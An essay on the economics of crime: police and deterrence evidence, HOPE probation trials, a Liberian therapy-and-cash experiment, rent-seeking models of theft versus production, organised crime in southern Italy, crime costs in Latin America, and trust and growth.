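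Two methods of estimating the effect of police numbers suggest that every 10 to 17 extra officers prevent one homicide a year, at a cost of $1.6–2.7 million for each life saved. Each extra officer prevents an estimated 18 to 24 serious crimes in all, from murder to car theft. The first method corrects counting errors but doesn't fully rule out that crime affects hiring. The second, which uses grants, is less precise because the grants explain only a small part of the differences in police numbers. The two give similar answers, which makes both more believable.

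The extra officers seem to work mainly by deterring people, since each one reduced arrests for serious crimes by 1.0 to 1.6 a year. These cities recorded 5.7 serious crimes for every such arrest, so if the risk of arrest had stayed the same, 18 to 24 fewer crimes would have meant three or four fewer arrests. Arrests fell by less than that, so the risk of arrest for each crime seems to have risen while total arrests fell. Kleiman's and Becker's models both predict this combination.

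Each officer also made 7 to 22 more arrests a year for minor offences. For drinking offences and drug possession, the increase per head was 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black residents as for white ones. Homicides per head also fell twice as much for Black residents. Chalfin and colleagues calculate that hiring enough officers to prevent one homicide would lead to 7 to 10 more incidents in which police use force.

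Extra officers may reduce crime for reasons other than the minor arrests they make. Braga, Schnell and Welsh's *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (2024) combined 59 tests of policing aimed at disorder, such as rowdy behaviour and run-down buildings. Crime fell most where police worked with residents to fix the conditions that caused trouble at particular spots. Aggressive enforcement against minor offences did not significantly reduce crime. Overall, crime also fell on nearby streets, so the police weren't simply moving it there.

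### Certainty against severity

The evidence suggests that harsher penalties are a poor substitute for police. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2024) concludes from a large body of research that the likelihood of punishment affects behaviour most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Decades of research have not shown that the death penalty deters crime. In *Swift and Certain Punishment*, Hahn (2025) puts the best estimates at 5–10% less crime for 10% more police, and 1–2% less crime for 10% more imprisonment. These estimates don't cleanly compare certainty with severity, because prisons also keep offenders off the streets and police can prevent crimes without punishing anyone. But certainty and severity compete for resources, since a cell used for one ten-year sentence can't also be used for ten one-year sentences.

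The severity of punishment still has some effect. Goncalves and Mello (2022), in *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?*, studied 1.7 million speeding tickets in Florida, where officers often wrote down a lower speed than they observed. Nearly a third of tickets were for exactly nine miles an hour over the limit, just below a $75 rise in the fine. Some officers wrote down lower speeds much more often than others on the same beat and shift, so similar drivers paid different fines depending on who stopped them. An extra $100 made a driver about 7% less likely to get another speeding ticket in the next year, and doubling the fine cut the likelihood by 13%.

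Drivers who had paid more faced the same fines for future offences as everyone else, so a perfectly informed driver in Becker's model would not have reacted. The effect was larger for drivers who had not met a strict officer before, which suggests that they were learning what speeding costs. The result can be explained without drivers influencing each other. The study's main weakness as evidence about crime is that speeding is a minor offence, and a driver pays the fine much sooner than an offender serves the last years of a long sentence.

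Prison sentences seem to deter less. *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) cites a study of felony arrests in Florida by David Lee and Justin McCrary. Penalties there rise sharply when an offender turns 18, but offending falls only slightly, as it would if offenders gave little weight to the future (a low δ).

Even the likelihood of punishment has limited influence. According to Tyler, perceived risk explained only about 5% of the differences in people's drug use in one study, and a risk below about 30% may have little or no effect. Suppose the police can punish ten of every 100 offences in a town. If they spread their efforts evenly, the risk is 10% and deters hardly anyone. If they concentrate on a district with 30 of the offences, the risk there is about 33%. This is a reason to concentrate enforcement even if offenders pay no attention to each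 other.

Tyler also describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, but returned to their old level once drivers realised that the real risk was still low. Becker's account predicts this pattern, which is evidence against tipping in this case. However, the police may have delivered less enforcement than was advertised, which is the kind of bluff Kleiman warned against.

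Tyler argues that people obey the law because they think the authorities are legitimate, and that this matters more than deterrence. Their view of the authorities depends largely on whether police and courts treat people fairly. People who respect the police may differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour is due to that respect. According to Tyler, they are also more willing to report crimes, as in Akerlof and Yellen's account of gangs.

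### Threats aimed at a few people

In focused deterrence, the authorities directly warn a small number of likely offenders, combining the threat of punishment with offers of help and pressure from the community. Suppose a city has ten violent gangs but only enough detectives and prosecutors to pursue one thoroughly. While all ten are shooting, each gang's risk of punishment is as small as it was for drivers in the full car park.

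In a simplified example, police, prosecutors, social workers and local residents meet members of all ten local gangs in the first week. They promise to investigate the next gang that shoots anyone, and they offer help to anyone who wants to leave. In the third week one gang shoots someone, and the police begin arresting its members for every offence they can prove. In the fourth week the organisers tell the other nine gangs what happened and why. Once the police have finished with the first gang, they renew the promise. No gang wants to shoot first, because the police would pursue it. The threat can still fail if several gangs shoot at once.

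In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, police and community leaders told gang members that violence would bring immediate and certain consequences, and according to Hahn, youth homicides fell by 63%. In High Point, where the authorities gave drug dealers a choice between stopping and facing prosecution, violent crime fell by 57%.

The average effect is much smaller than in these famous cases. An earlier review, *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021), covered 24 evaluations, none of them randomised and all but one from the United States. Braga, Turchan and Weisburd (2026), in *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, brought the total to 50. Crime was 23% lower with the programmes than in the comparison groups, and 16% lower in the nine randomised trials. The 16% figure is probably more reliable, because a city may start a programme after an unusually violent year, when violence would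 have fallen anyway. Braga and colleagues also report that many programmes were hard to carry out as planned or to keep going, and that it is still unclear which parts of them reduce crime.

The largest reductions came from programmes against gang and gun violence, where the coordination account is most useful. A gang member may carry a gun because he expects his rivals to carry theirs, so a threat that restrains all the gangs at once also removes a reason for each to shoot. Becker's account can explain the same result, because gang members who get a personal warning face a higher risk than before. We can't tell from the average reduction which account is right. It would be about the same whether crime fell by 16% everywhere or fell almost to zero in one place in six and stayed the same elsewhere.

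### Hawaii's probation experiment and its replication

Probation lets offenders stay out of prison if they follow certain rules, such as not taking drugs. In ordinary probation, officers often let violations pile up until a judge sends the offender to prison. Hawaii's HOPE programme, which began in 2004, instead punished every violation quickly and mildly. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes the programme.

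A judge warned new probationers in open court that every violation would have consequences. The probationers then took random drug tests about six times a month, compared with one scheduled test a month in ordinary probation. Anyone who failed or missed a test usually had a hearing within 72 hours and typically spent a few days in jail before returning to probation. Only people who failed repeatedly had to enter drug treatment. Probation officers reported violations on a two-page form, and hearings averaged less than seven minutes, so the courts could handle every case.

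Hawken and Kleiman advised starting with a small group and adding people as violations fell, for the same reason as in the car park example. Hawaii's programme started with 35 probationers and reached 1,500 people in four years.

In a randomised trial of HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, 13% of the HOPE group's drug tests were positive, against 46% in the control group, according to Martin's *A hopeful approach*. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, reports that judges sentenced HOPE probationers to 138 days of incarceration on average, compared with 267 days for the control group. Longer jail terms for a first violation worked no better than shorter ones, which is further evidence that certainty matters more than severity. The gap between the groups narrowed with time, and after 76 months HOPE probationers had 0.91 new charges each,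 against 1.12 in the control group.

The agency then paid for a randomised trial of 1,504 people in four counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The table compares the trial's final results, from the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018), with the one-year arrest figures from Hawaii.

| Percentage of probationers | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
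|---|---|---|
| **Hawaii: new arrest** | 21 | 47 |
| **Four counties: new arrest** | 40 | 44 |
| **Four counties: new conviction** | 28 | 26 |
| **Four counties: probation revoked** | 25 | 22 |

HOPE probationers in the four counties missed fewer appointments and paid more of their fines, but the researchers found no reduction in reoffending.

Supporters of the approach blame how the trial was set up. The Marron Institute's *Experimental Findings on HOPE Probation* argues that jail terms averaged more than ten days per violation, compared with about two in Hawaii's current practice. Probationers also had too many rules, and some counties jailed people for not paying fees. The evaluation began on the first day, before probationers believed the threat, and the first entrants did much worse than later ones.

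The four counties seem to have stayed in the high-violation state that Hawken and Kleiman wanted to avoid. There, 89% of HOPE probationers broke at least one rule, while in Hawaii's pilot project more than half never failed or missed a drug test in the first year. The two figures count different things, and close monitoring also reveals more violations. But it is hard to blame inconsistent punishment, because *Outcome Findings HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* reports that implementation was very good to excellent. A separate trial in Delaware also found little effect on arrests.

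A combined analysis of 24 evaluations supports the disappointing result. *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs* (Pattavina, Long and colleagues, 2024) found a statistically significant but small reduction in reoffending. The effect didn't depend much on the programme's features, which weakens the argument that a better design would have succeeded.

The difference most likely arose because Hawaii was an unusually favourable place to try the idea. Its probation officers all had master's degrees in social work and training in therapy, and its courts, police and jails worked closely together. About two thirds of the participants used methamphetamine. HOPE made punishment certain for a failed drug test but didn't change the risk of arrest for burglary, so it could prevent burglaries mainly by getting people off drugs. That would help most where drug use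 was causing their crimes.

HOPE is also weak evidence for tipping. If the court punishes every violation, a probationer's risk doesn't depend on how many others break the rules, so the lone offender's calculation explains his behaviour. The coordination account explains only how a court with limited time can keep punishing every violation.

### The weight of the future

The more patient people are, the more they fear losing an honest job. Suppose a worker earns 2,000 a year more in a job than they could without it, and would lose it for good if convicted of theft. If δ is 0.75, the future extra earnings are worth 6,000 (2,000 × 0.75/0.25). With a one-in-ten chance of conviction, the expected loss from stealing is 600, so stealing 500 isn't worthwhile. If δ is 0.6, the future extra earnings are worth only 3,000 and the expected loss is 300, so stealing 500 is worthwhile.

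Åkerlund and colleagues tested whether impatient children are more likely to become offenders. In 1966, schools in the Stockholm area asked 13-year-olds whether they would prefer the equivalent of 900 kronor now or 9,000 in five years. The 13% who chose the 900 had a δ below about 0.63 a year. The researchers linked 13,606 of the children to records of criminal convictions up to age 31.

The impatient children were more likely to become offenders. The link was about a third as strong as the link between intelligence and crime, and it was strongest for property crime. Part of the link arose because impatient children got less education. The question was hypothetical, and the researchers could show only a correlation, although they adjusted for the parents' education and income.

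The review *Value preference in forensic population* describes two smaller studies that followed people over time and disagreed. One found no link between impatience and later offending among 213 men on parole with drug or alcohol problems. The other followed 411 men from the age of 18 to 56 and found a link. The Stockholm study may help explain the disagreement, because impatience there was a better predictor of whether people offended than of how often, and all the men on parole had already offended.

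If impatience contributes to crime, teaching people to think ahead might reduce crime. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 999 men in Monrovia, Liberia, most of whom lived partly by theft, robbery or drug dealing. A public draw gave some of them eight weeks of therapy in groups of 20, which met three times a week with leaders who were mostly former fighters or criminals. The men practised planning, controlling anger and living as ordinary members of society. A second draw gave some of the men $200, about three months' earnings, so some received therapy, some cash, some both and some neither.

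The table shows the change in an index of crime, violence and hostility, compared with men who got neither therapy nor cash. Changes are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the men differed from each other.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Therapy only** | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| **Cash only** | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| **Therapy and cash** | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

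After ten years, men who had received therapy, with or without cash, reported about half as many thefts and robberies as the comparison group. Nearly all the improvement came from the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start. Almost all of the 30 experts who made forecasts had expected therapy alone to have no effect after ten years.

The men who received both therapy and cash also became more patient, as measured partly by games played for real money. Their self-esteem and mental health improved too, so the trial can't show that greater patience reduced crime. The trial's main weakness is that the men reported their own crimes, since Liberia has no usable police records. The researchers checked some answers about theft, drug use and other sensitive matters by spending several days with the men, and found no sign that therapy had made them less truthful. The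 effect may also not carry over to other places. In Chicago, a similar programme for nearly 5,000 students cut arrests by about half while it was running, but the effect soon faded.

The coordination account isn't needed to explain the Liberian result, because the men who changed did so while most of the offenders around them were untreated. The researchers recruited no more than about a tenth of the high-risk men in any neighbourhood, to limit the treated men's influence on the others, so the trial can't show whether treating most offenders in a neighbourhood would have a larger effect.

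### Honest work

In the example of the thief with a job, raising the wage has much the same effect as raising δ. If the job paid only 1,500 a year more than the alternative, a theft would put 450 of income at risk on average, so stealing 500 would become worthwhile. This is difficult to test by comparing rich and poor places, because crime also lowers incomes.

The Liberian trial is a cleaner test. Most men who received the $200 put it into small businesses such as street trading. A month later, their earnings, savings and employment had improved a good deal, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Yet the men who received only cash committed about as much crime as those who received nothing, and their economic gains disappeared within a year.

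Good jobs could still reduce crime, because a secure job gives a person much more to lose than a single grant does. The men received the cash whether or not they went on stealing, and they couldn't lose money they had already spent if they were convicted. The men who received both therapy and cash were doing somewhat better economically after ten years, but the evidence for that is weak, and they may have earned more because they gave up crime.

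Some evidence suggests that money affects crime. Åkerlund and colleagues describe research by Brian Jacob, Lars Lefgren and Enrico Moretti, who used changes in the weather to study local crime from week to week. A week with unusually low crime tended to follow one with unusually high crime, perhaps because thieves who had done well needed to steal less. Chalfin and colleagues count summer jobs for disadvantaged young people among the promising ways to reduce crime without more police, but warn that such social programmes are often hard to expand.

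The coordination account adds most in explaining why the Liberian businesses failed. Illness and bad weather ruined some of them, but others failed because thieves robbed them or officials seized their goods. A man who gives up stealing to run a stall can lose it to someone who still steals. In Becker's model, an offender takes the return to honest work as given, but in Monrovia that return depended partly on how many other people were honest.

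## How theft and production compete

When thieves robbed a stall in Monrovia, the owner lost his stock and the thieves gained it. The goods still existed, but theft makes a country poorer because thieves spend time and effort stealing and other people spend time and effort guarding against them, as the economist Gordon Tullock explained in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies and Theft* (1967). Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, describes the general idea that a transfer makes society poorer when people use up real resources trying to capture it. Economists call this rent-seeking, and it includes lobbying for a tariff as well as theft.

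### What a thief costs everyone else

The economist David Friedman explains in his article *Crime* why the loss can be as large as the amount stolen. Suppose porters in the merchants' town earn 10 a day and thieves earn 16. Porters turn to theft until the easy targets run out and a thief earns no more than a porter. If 20 porters have switched by then, they steal goods worth 200 a day instead of doing work worth the same amount. Their victims lose 200 a day and the thieves earn no more than they did as porters, so the town loses 200 a day.

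A gifted thief who takes 15 a day gains 5 by stealing, which offsets a little of this loss. Spending on locks, alarms and guard dogs adds to it. If owners spend 80 a day on them, the town loses up to 280.

The effort that goes into stealing also depends on how many people compete for the same goods. In Tullock's 1980 model, each contender's chance of winning a prize equals his share of the total effort. Two equally able thieves competing for a chest worth 100 put in effort worth 50 between them, while ten put in effort worth 90. So the thieves use up nearly the whole value of what they steal only when there are many of them.

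The last part of the loss is the goods that nobody makes. A weaver can produce an extra bolt of cloth for 8 and sell it for 10. If thieves take one bolt in four, the extra bolt brings in 7.5 on average, so the weaver doesn't make it. The town loses the 2 it would have gained, although nobody has stolen anything. Hobbes was describing this kind of loss when he complained that there would be "no place for industry". The value of stolen goods is therefore a poor guide to what theft costs, since a town where nobody owns anything worth taking may record very little theft.

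Friedman points out that spending $100 to stop a $10 theft wastes more than the theft does, so a town shouldn't necessarily try to prevent every theft. Extra guards are worth paying for only while each dollar spent on them saves more than a dollar.

### An economy with two incomes

In Friedman's example, theft stops growing once there is little left worth stealing. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?*, showed that theft can also lead to more theft, because thieves make honest work less rewarding.

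Their model describes a farming economy. A farmer can grow a market crop, which yields 10 but can be stolen, or a subsistence crop, which yields only 3 but is safe. Anyone can also become a thief, and each thief takes up to 6. Farmers switch to the subsistence crop if theft would leave them with less than 3, so thieves together can take at most 7 from each farmer who grows the market crop. The table shows what people earn when everyone who doesn't steal grows the market crop.

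| Share of people who steal | Each producer keeps | Each thief takes | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| **20%** | 8.5 | 6 | 8 |
| **40%** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **50%** | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| **60%** | 3 | 4.7 | 4 |
| **70%** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **80%** | 3 | 1.8 | 2 |

If nobody steals, the first person to try it would get 6 instead of 10, so nobody does. If half the people steal, producers keep 4 and thieves take 6, so more producers turn to theft. This continues until 70% of people steal. By then the thieves are competing for the same crops, and each earns 3, the same as a producer or a subsistence farmer. If more than 70% stole, thieves would do better to go back to farming.

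The same economy can therefore settle at an income of 10 with no theft or at an income of 3 with a great deal of it. The tipping point is 40% thieves. Stealing and producing both pay 6 there, so nobody has a reason to switch, but one more thief would make stealing pay better, and one fewer would make producing pay better. In general, if a is what a producer makes, b is what a thief can take and c is what safe work pays, the tipping point is a/b − 1 thieves per producer, and the low-income outcome has a/c − 1 thieves per producer. Both outcomes are possible when b lies between c and a.

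In Kleiman's car park, more offenders meant a lower risk of punishment for each. This model has no punishment, but more thieves mean a lower reward for honesty. Everyone in it would prefer the honest outcome, whereas Al and Bob each did better when both broke the rule. This makes the economy a stag hunt with many players. A farmer who expects fewer than 40% of the others to steal does better to grow the market crop.

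If better locks cut what a thief can take from 6 to 4, the tipping point rises from 40% to 60%, so an honest economy can withstand more thieves. But an economy that has already settled at the low income stays there, because thieves there were already getting only 3. The low-income outcome disappears only when a thief can take less than 3. This is why Murphy and colleagues wrote in *Why Is Rent-Seeking So Costly to Growth?* that the bad equilibrium "will not be affected by minor improvements of property rights". Without better locks, a temporary crackdown could still work if it brought the share of thieves below 40% before it ended.

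Better farming doesn't help the poor economy either. If new seed raises the yield from 10 to 15, income in an honest economy rises by half. In the thieving economy, producers still keep 3, and the extra food supports more thieves, whose share rises from 70% to 80%. Raising the safe income works better. If safe work paid 5 instead of 3, the low income would rise to 5 and the share of thieves would fall to 50%. If it paid more than 6, nobody would steal. In this model, crime depends on how much honest people keep, and they may keep none of an increase in what they produce.

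No real country has seven thieves for every three workers, but Murphy and colleagues define rent-seeking as "any redistributive activity that takes up resources", which also covers needless lawsuits and officials who sell permits. They argue that official corruption is especially bad for growth, because new businesses need more permits than established ones and have less money for bribes. A project that takes ten years to pay off is also at risk of being seized by officials throughout those ten years. The paper gives examples such as Peru and Russia after communism but doesn't test these claims.

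In a companion paper, Murphy and colleagues add that talented people who could have started firms may find rent-seeking more rewarding. They report that countries with a larger share of engineering students grow faster and those with a larger share of law students grow more slowly. This is weak evidence, since fast growth also creates jobs for engineers, and lawyers write the contracts that honest businesses use.

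### The argument in premises

The model combines two claims that economists often study separately. Together with the theory of repeated games, these claims form the argument that crime and poverty are one problem.

1. Where people expect theft, fraud or broken promises, they keep less of what honest work produces, so they do less of it.
2. Where honest people keep less, more people steal or cheat.
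3. Repeated dealings, shared reputations, courts and police can make honesty pay better than cheating.
4. Therefore, whatever makes cooperation pay in this way reduces crime and raises income, and each improvement strengthens the other.

Hobbes argued for premise 1, and Tullock's account of wasted effort extends it. Premise 2 follows from Becker's model. Murphy and colleagues combined the two premises, but nobody in their model has a reputation or a future to lose, so the model takes the thief's opportunities as given. Hume came closest to the whole argument, because he thought that future dealings keep people honest and that dishonesty ruins commerce.

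*Breaking Latin America's Cycle of Low Growth and Violence* (Goldfajn and Valdés, 2024), an article for policymakers on the International Monetary Fund's blog, describes a vicious circle in which crime deters investment and tourism and drives people to emigrate, while recessions, inflation and inequality lead to more violence. Ilan Goldfajn is president of the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region. Alvarado and Ibáñez (2024) call crime "a tax on development", which is a version of premise 1. The comparison understates the problem, because tax revenue can fund public services.

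Crime and poverty can be one problem even if there aren't two equilibria. Suppose that cutting theft by 10% raises honest earnings by 2%, and that this rise cuts theft by a further 5%. That cut raises earnings by another 1%, which cuts theft by another 2.5%, and so on. In total, theft falls by 20% and earnings rise by 4%, so the feedback doubles the original effect. If the 2% rise in earnings had cut theft by 12% instead, each round would be larger than the last, and the town would move to a different equilibrium. How far crime and poverty are one problem therefore depends on the size of both effects, and if either is weak, they are largely separate problems.

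### Organised crime in southern Italy

The most careful measurement of premise 1 compares places that organised crime reached late with similar places that it largely missed. Until the early 1970s, Apulia and Basilicata, in the south-east of Italy, had little organised crime and were among the country's fastest-growing regions. Then tobacco smuggling became the most profitable criminal business in Italy. Its main route had moved to the Adriatic coast, and mafia groups from Sicily, Campania and Calabria set up bases there. The state had also sent many suspected mafia members to live in the two regions, to separate them from their organisations, and this helped organised crime spread. After an earthquake in 1980, relief money attracted more organised crime to Basilicata.

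Pinotti (2011), in *The Economic Consequences of Organized Crime*, used a method called synthetic control to estimate how Apulia and Basilicata would have developed without organized crime. He built an imaginary region from 58% Abruzzo, 40% Molise and 2% Sardinia, choosing the weights so that it resembled the two regions as closely as possible in the 1950s and early 1960s. The real and imaginary regions stayed almost identical until the early 1970s, several years beyond the period used to choose the weights. Apulia and Basilicata then fell behind, and by the end of a thirty-year period their output per person was 16% lower than the imaginary region's, a loss of about 0.6 percentage points of growth a year. The gap in murder rates rose from zero to three per 100,000 people in 1975, about twice Italy's average rate.

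Electricity use fell even further behind than output did. Illegal workshops use electricity too, so a move into the black market, where official statistics would miss people's work, doesn't seem to explain the gap in output. Private investment held up until the violence began and fell a couple of years later, so investors don't seem to have foreseen a slump for other reasons. Public investment, which was less productive, gradually replaced private investment.

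When Pinotti applied the same method to regions without much organised crime, only Sardinia showed a larger drop in output, so a gap of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance. The results were similar for Apulia and Basilicata separately, although the earthquake hit only Basilicata. The oil price rise of 1973–4 is harder to rule out as a cause. It could have hurt heavy industry in Apulia, such as the steelworks at Taranto, more than industry in Abruzzo and Molise, and this would also have lowered electricity use. Becker and Klößner (2017) repeated the calculation with different software in *Estimating the economic costs of organized crime by synthetic control methods* and found a loss slightly smaller than 16%.

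Pinotti's results are less favourable to premise 2. He also estimated the effect of violence by using murders in Sicily, Campania and Calabria to predict how much mafia activity spilled over into Apulia and Basilicata. The estimated damage was about twice as large as in a simple comparison of murders and output. One explanation is that growth attracts organised crime, which hides some of the damage in the simple comparison. If so, the 16% figure is too low, but prosperity also increases crime by giving criminals more to take.

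### How rackets take a firm's profit

Criminals can also take a producer's income through rackets. Pinotti describes some that force firms to buy overpriced supplies or hire the criminal organisation's friends. A small overcharge can take most of a firm's profit. If a shop sells goods for 100, spends 60 on supplies and makes a profit of 10, a 10% overcharge on supplies costs it 6. A shop whose competitors don't pay the racket can't raise its prices to make up the difference, so it may close or never open.

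A contractor who builds roads for the government is better placed because he can add the overcharge to the bill. Economists have therefore expected rackets to concentrate on firms that face little competition. This may explain why private investment in Apulia and Basilicata fell while public investment rose. The anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone estimated that more than a fifth of the Mafia's profits came from public investment. Pinotti tentatively suggests that criminal groups bribed or threatened local politicians to bring in public money.

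Rackets support premise 1 most directly when they take a share of a firm's earnings, because this lowers the return on expanding the firm. Goldfajn and Valdés also cite IMF research finding that crime reduces firms' productivity and hampers innovation. But badly run firms may be easier to threaten, so part of this link may come from low productivity leading to crime.

### What crime costs Latin America

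Latin America and the Caribbean have 8% of the world's population and nearly a third of its homicides. In *The Costs of Crime and Violence*, a report for the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), Perez-Vincent, Puebla and colleagues (2024) estimated that the direct costs of crime in 22 of the region's countries came to 3.4% of GDP in 2022. That total equals 78% of what the region's governments spend on education, according to the IDB's *High Crime Costs Burden Latin America and the Caribbean*, and has hardly changed since the bank's previous study.

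*Crime costs Latam and Caribbean almost what region spends in education*, a news report, gives the breakdown.

| Cost | Share of the total | Percentage of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| **Security paid for by businesses** | 47% | 1.6 |
| **Public spending on crime prevention and justice** | 31% | 1.1 |
| **Productive time lost** | 22% | 0.8 |

The last row covers people who were killed, injured or imprisoned. The total depends on which items the researchers count, since Goldfajn and Valdés put public spending on security alone at 1.9% of GDP. The total leaves out the value of stolen goods, which is right if the aim is to exclude transfers. But it also leaves out thieves' own time and the goods that people didn't make for fear of theft, so it measures only part of the loss Tullock described.

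Safe countries also pay for police and locks. Direct costs in six European countries, including Poland, Portugal and Sweden, were 42% lower, at about 2% of GDP. The extra cost of crime in a dangerous region is therefore closer to 1.4% of GDP than to 3.4%. The first row of the table is the main support for premise 1, because an honest firm has to pay for guards out of its earnings.

IMF researchers also tried to measure the lost production. Bisca, Chau and colleagues (2024) found in *Violent Crime and Insecurity in Latin America and the Caribbean* that municipalities with 10% higher homicide rates have about 4% less economic activity. Goldfajn and Valdés report that halving homicides in violent municipalities could raise their output by up to 30%, based on satellite measurements of light at night. The two figures are consistent, since the first implies a gain of about 32% from halving homicides,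 but they may not be independent evidence. Poverty may cause some of the violence, and bad local government may cause both.

Goldfajn and Valdés cite an estimate that reducing homicides across the region to the global average would add 0.5 percentage points to its annual growth. Over thirty years, this would make the region about 16% richer than it would otherwise be. Pinotti's estimate for southern Italy is almost the same size, although he measured the effect of organised crime arriving rather than of homicides falling.

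The region also provides some evidence for premise 2. Goldfajn and Valdés report that homicides rise by 6% in the year after a recession and by 10% in the year after inflation goes above 10%. The order of events suggests that hard times lead to violence, but a political crisis could cause both, and a government that is short of money may also cut its police. The premise is also mainly about theft, and homicide is a poor stand-in for it. In Monrovia, cash grants temporarily raised men's earnings without reducing their crimes.

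A recession raises homicides by 6%, and across municipalities, 6% more homicides go with about 2.4% less economic activity. Combining these figures into a feedback loop, in which lower activity raises homicides again, would count any effect of poverty on violence twice, because the second figure already includes it.

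## Whether trust makes countries richer

Crime statistics omit the deals that people never make because they expect to be cheated. The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1972 that a lack of mutual confidence explains much of the world's poverty, since "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust". Economists have tried to test this by comparing countries' incomes with generalised trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The Maghribi traders needed less generalised trust because they learned from gossip whom to avoid.

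### How trust could raise incomes

Algan and Cahuc (2013), in *Trust, Growth and Well-being*, explain the mechanism with a game between two strangers. Suppose each can put 100 into a shop, they will never deal with each other again, and no court can tell who cheated. If both are honest, each gets the 100 back with a profit of 25. If only one is honest, the cheat takes everything and gains 150, while the honest partner loses 100. If both cheat, each loses 100.

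Some people are honest anyway, because they would feel bad about cheating. If a share s of strangers is honest, an honest person who invests gains 25s − 100(1 − s) on average, which is positive only if s is above 80%. In general, with an investment of I and a profit of Y, honest people invest if

s > I / (I + Y).

This is the confidence needed for a single deal with a stranger. People decide whether to open the shop based on what they believe s to be, but its success depends on the actual s. If 85% of people are honest but everyone thinks only 60% are, no honest person invests, and each misses an average gain of 6.25. If 60% are honest and everyone thinks 85% are, honest people invest and lose 25 on average. Trust therefore makes people richer only if enough other people are honest.

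The same game may explain why mistrust can last for generations. In Algan and Cahuc's model, parents take pride in raising an honest child only if the child ends up doing business with others. Where fewer than 80% of people are honest, honest people don't invest, so parents have no reason to teach honesty, and the next generation is no more trustworthy.

### What the survey question measures

The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, asks people to choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". A country's trust score is the percentage who choose the first answer. Roth (2024), in *Trust and Growth*, collected scores for 75 countries between 1980 and 2015. Scores averaged 28% and ranged from 3.5% in Trinidad and Tobago to 68% in Norway.

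Nowrasteh and Forrester of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubt that these scores mean much (*Trust Doesn't Explain Regional U.S. Economic Development*, 2019). They point out that being careful isn't the same as distrusting people. When other researchers replaced the second answer with one that expressed distrust, Americans scored higher than the Japanese, although Japan scores at least as high on the usual question. Iran's score fell from 65% to 11% between one round of the survey and the next, which is hard to believe. 74% of Swedes and 41% of Tanzanians say that most people can be trusted, yet the two groups behave much alike in experiments where they send money to a stranger who may keep it.

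A better test is to observe people who don't know they are in an experiment. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, used 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. An experimenter handed each wallet to a worker at the front desk of a bank, hotel, post office, museum or public office, said it had been lying in the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held money, usually the equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted how many workers emailed the owner within 100 days.

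Workers were more likely to report a wallet if it contained money, according to a later paper, *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*. *To Steal or Not to Steal* gives return rates for wallets with money of 82% in Sweden and Denmark, 16% in Mexico and 14% in Peru. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people returned many more wallets in countries that scored high on the World Values Survey's trust question. A similar question from another survey, which asks whether people have only the best intentions, did not predict returns.

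So the usual question seems to rank countries fairly well, despite its vague wording. It is less useful for measuring how trustworthy people are, because people underestimate each other. According to the World Happiness Report (2025), people return more lost wallets in countries where they expect to get their own back, but the University of Oxford (2025), summarising the report, put actual returns at around twice what people expect. If people are as pessimistic about business partners, they are turning down some shops that would have made money. However, a receptionist who returns a wallet at work may still cheat a business partner.

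### Trusting countries grow faster

In 1997 the economists Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer compared 29 market economies. Among countries with similar starting incomes, education and prices for investment goods, they found that a trust score 10 points higher went with about 0.8 percentage points more growth a year between 1980 and 1992. Over those twelve years, the extra growth would make a country about 10% richer.

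For eight of the countries, the trust scores came from the early 1990s, near the end of the period over which growth was measured. Knack and Keefer thought this didn't matter, because countries' scores in the two rounds of the survey had a correlation of 0.91. Roth objects that the correlation would be just as high if trust had risen by the same amount everywhere.

Later studies gave weaker results. Roth describes one by Niclas Berggren and two colleagues that covered 63 countries and growth in the 1990s. After they removed unusual cases, especially China, the link between trust and growth was statistically significant in only 10% of 1,140 versions of the calculation, and it was on average about half as strong as earlier studies had found.

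Even a strong correlation between trust and national wealth wouldn't show that trust makes countries richer. In a column for VoxEU, an economics website, Algan and Cahuc note that people may trust each other more because they live in a rich country with institutions that work.

### Trust inherited from emigrants

To get around this problem, Algan and Cahuc needed to know how much people trusted each other long before anyone had surveyed them about it. In *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), they looked for traces of that trust in the United States, assuming that parents pass on some of their attitudes to their children. Their method has four steps.

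1. Take Americans who told the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, which country their ancestors came from. To measure the trust that Italians had handed down by 1935, select Italian Americans whose ancestors left Italy by about 1910.
2. Compare their answers to the trust question with those of Swedish Americans of the same age, sex, education, income, employment status and religion. Treat the remaining difference as inherited from Italy and Sweden.
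3. Do the same for 2000, using a separate group of Americans whose ancestors left by about 1975.
4. Check whether the countries where inherited trust rose relative to Sweden between 1935 and 2000 also gained on Sweden in income.

Italy's current prosperity has little effect on whether someone in Ohio trusts their neighbours, so the method makes it less likely that the link between trust and income comes from income's effect on trust. Comparing each country with its own past also removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as climate.

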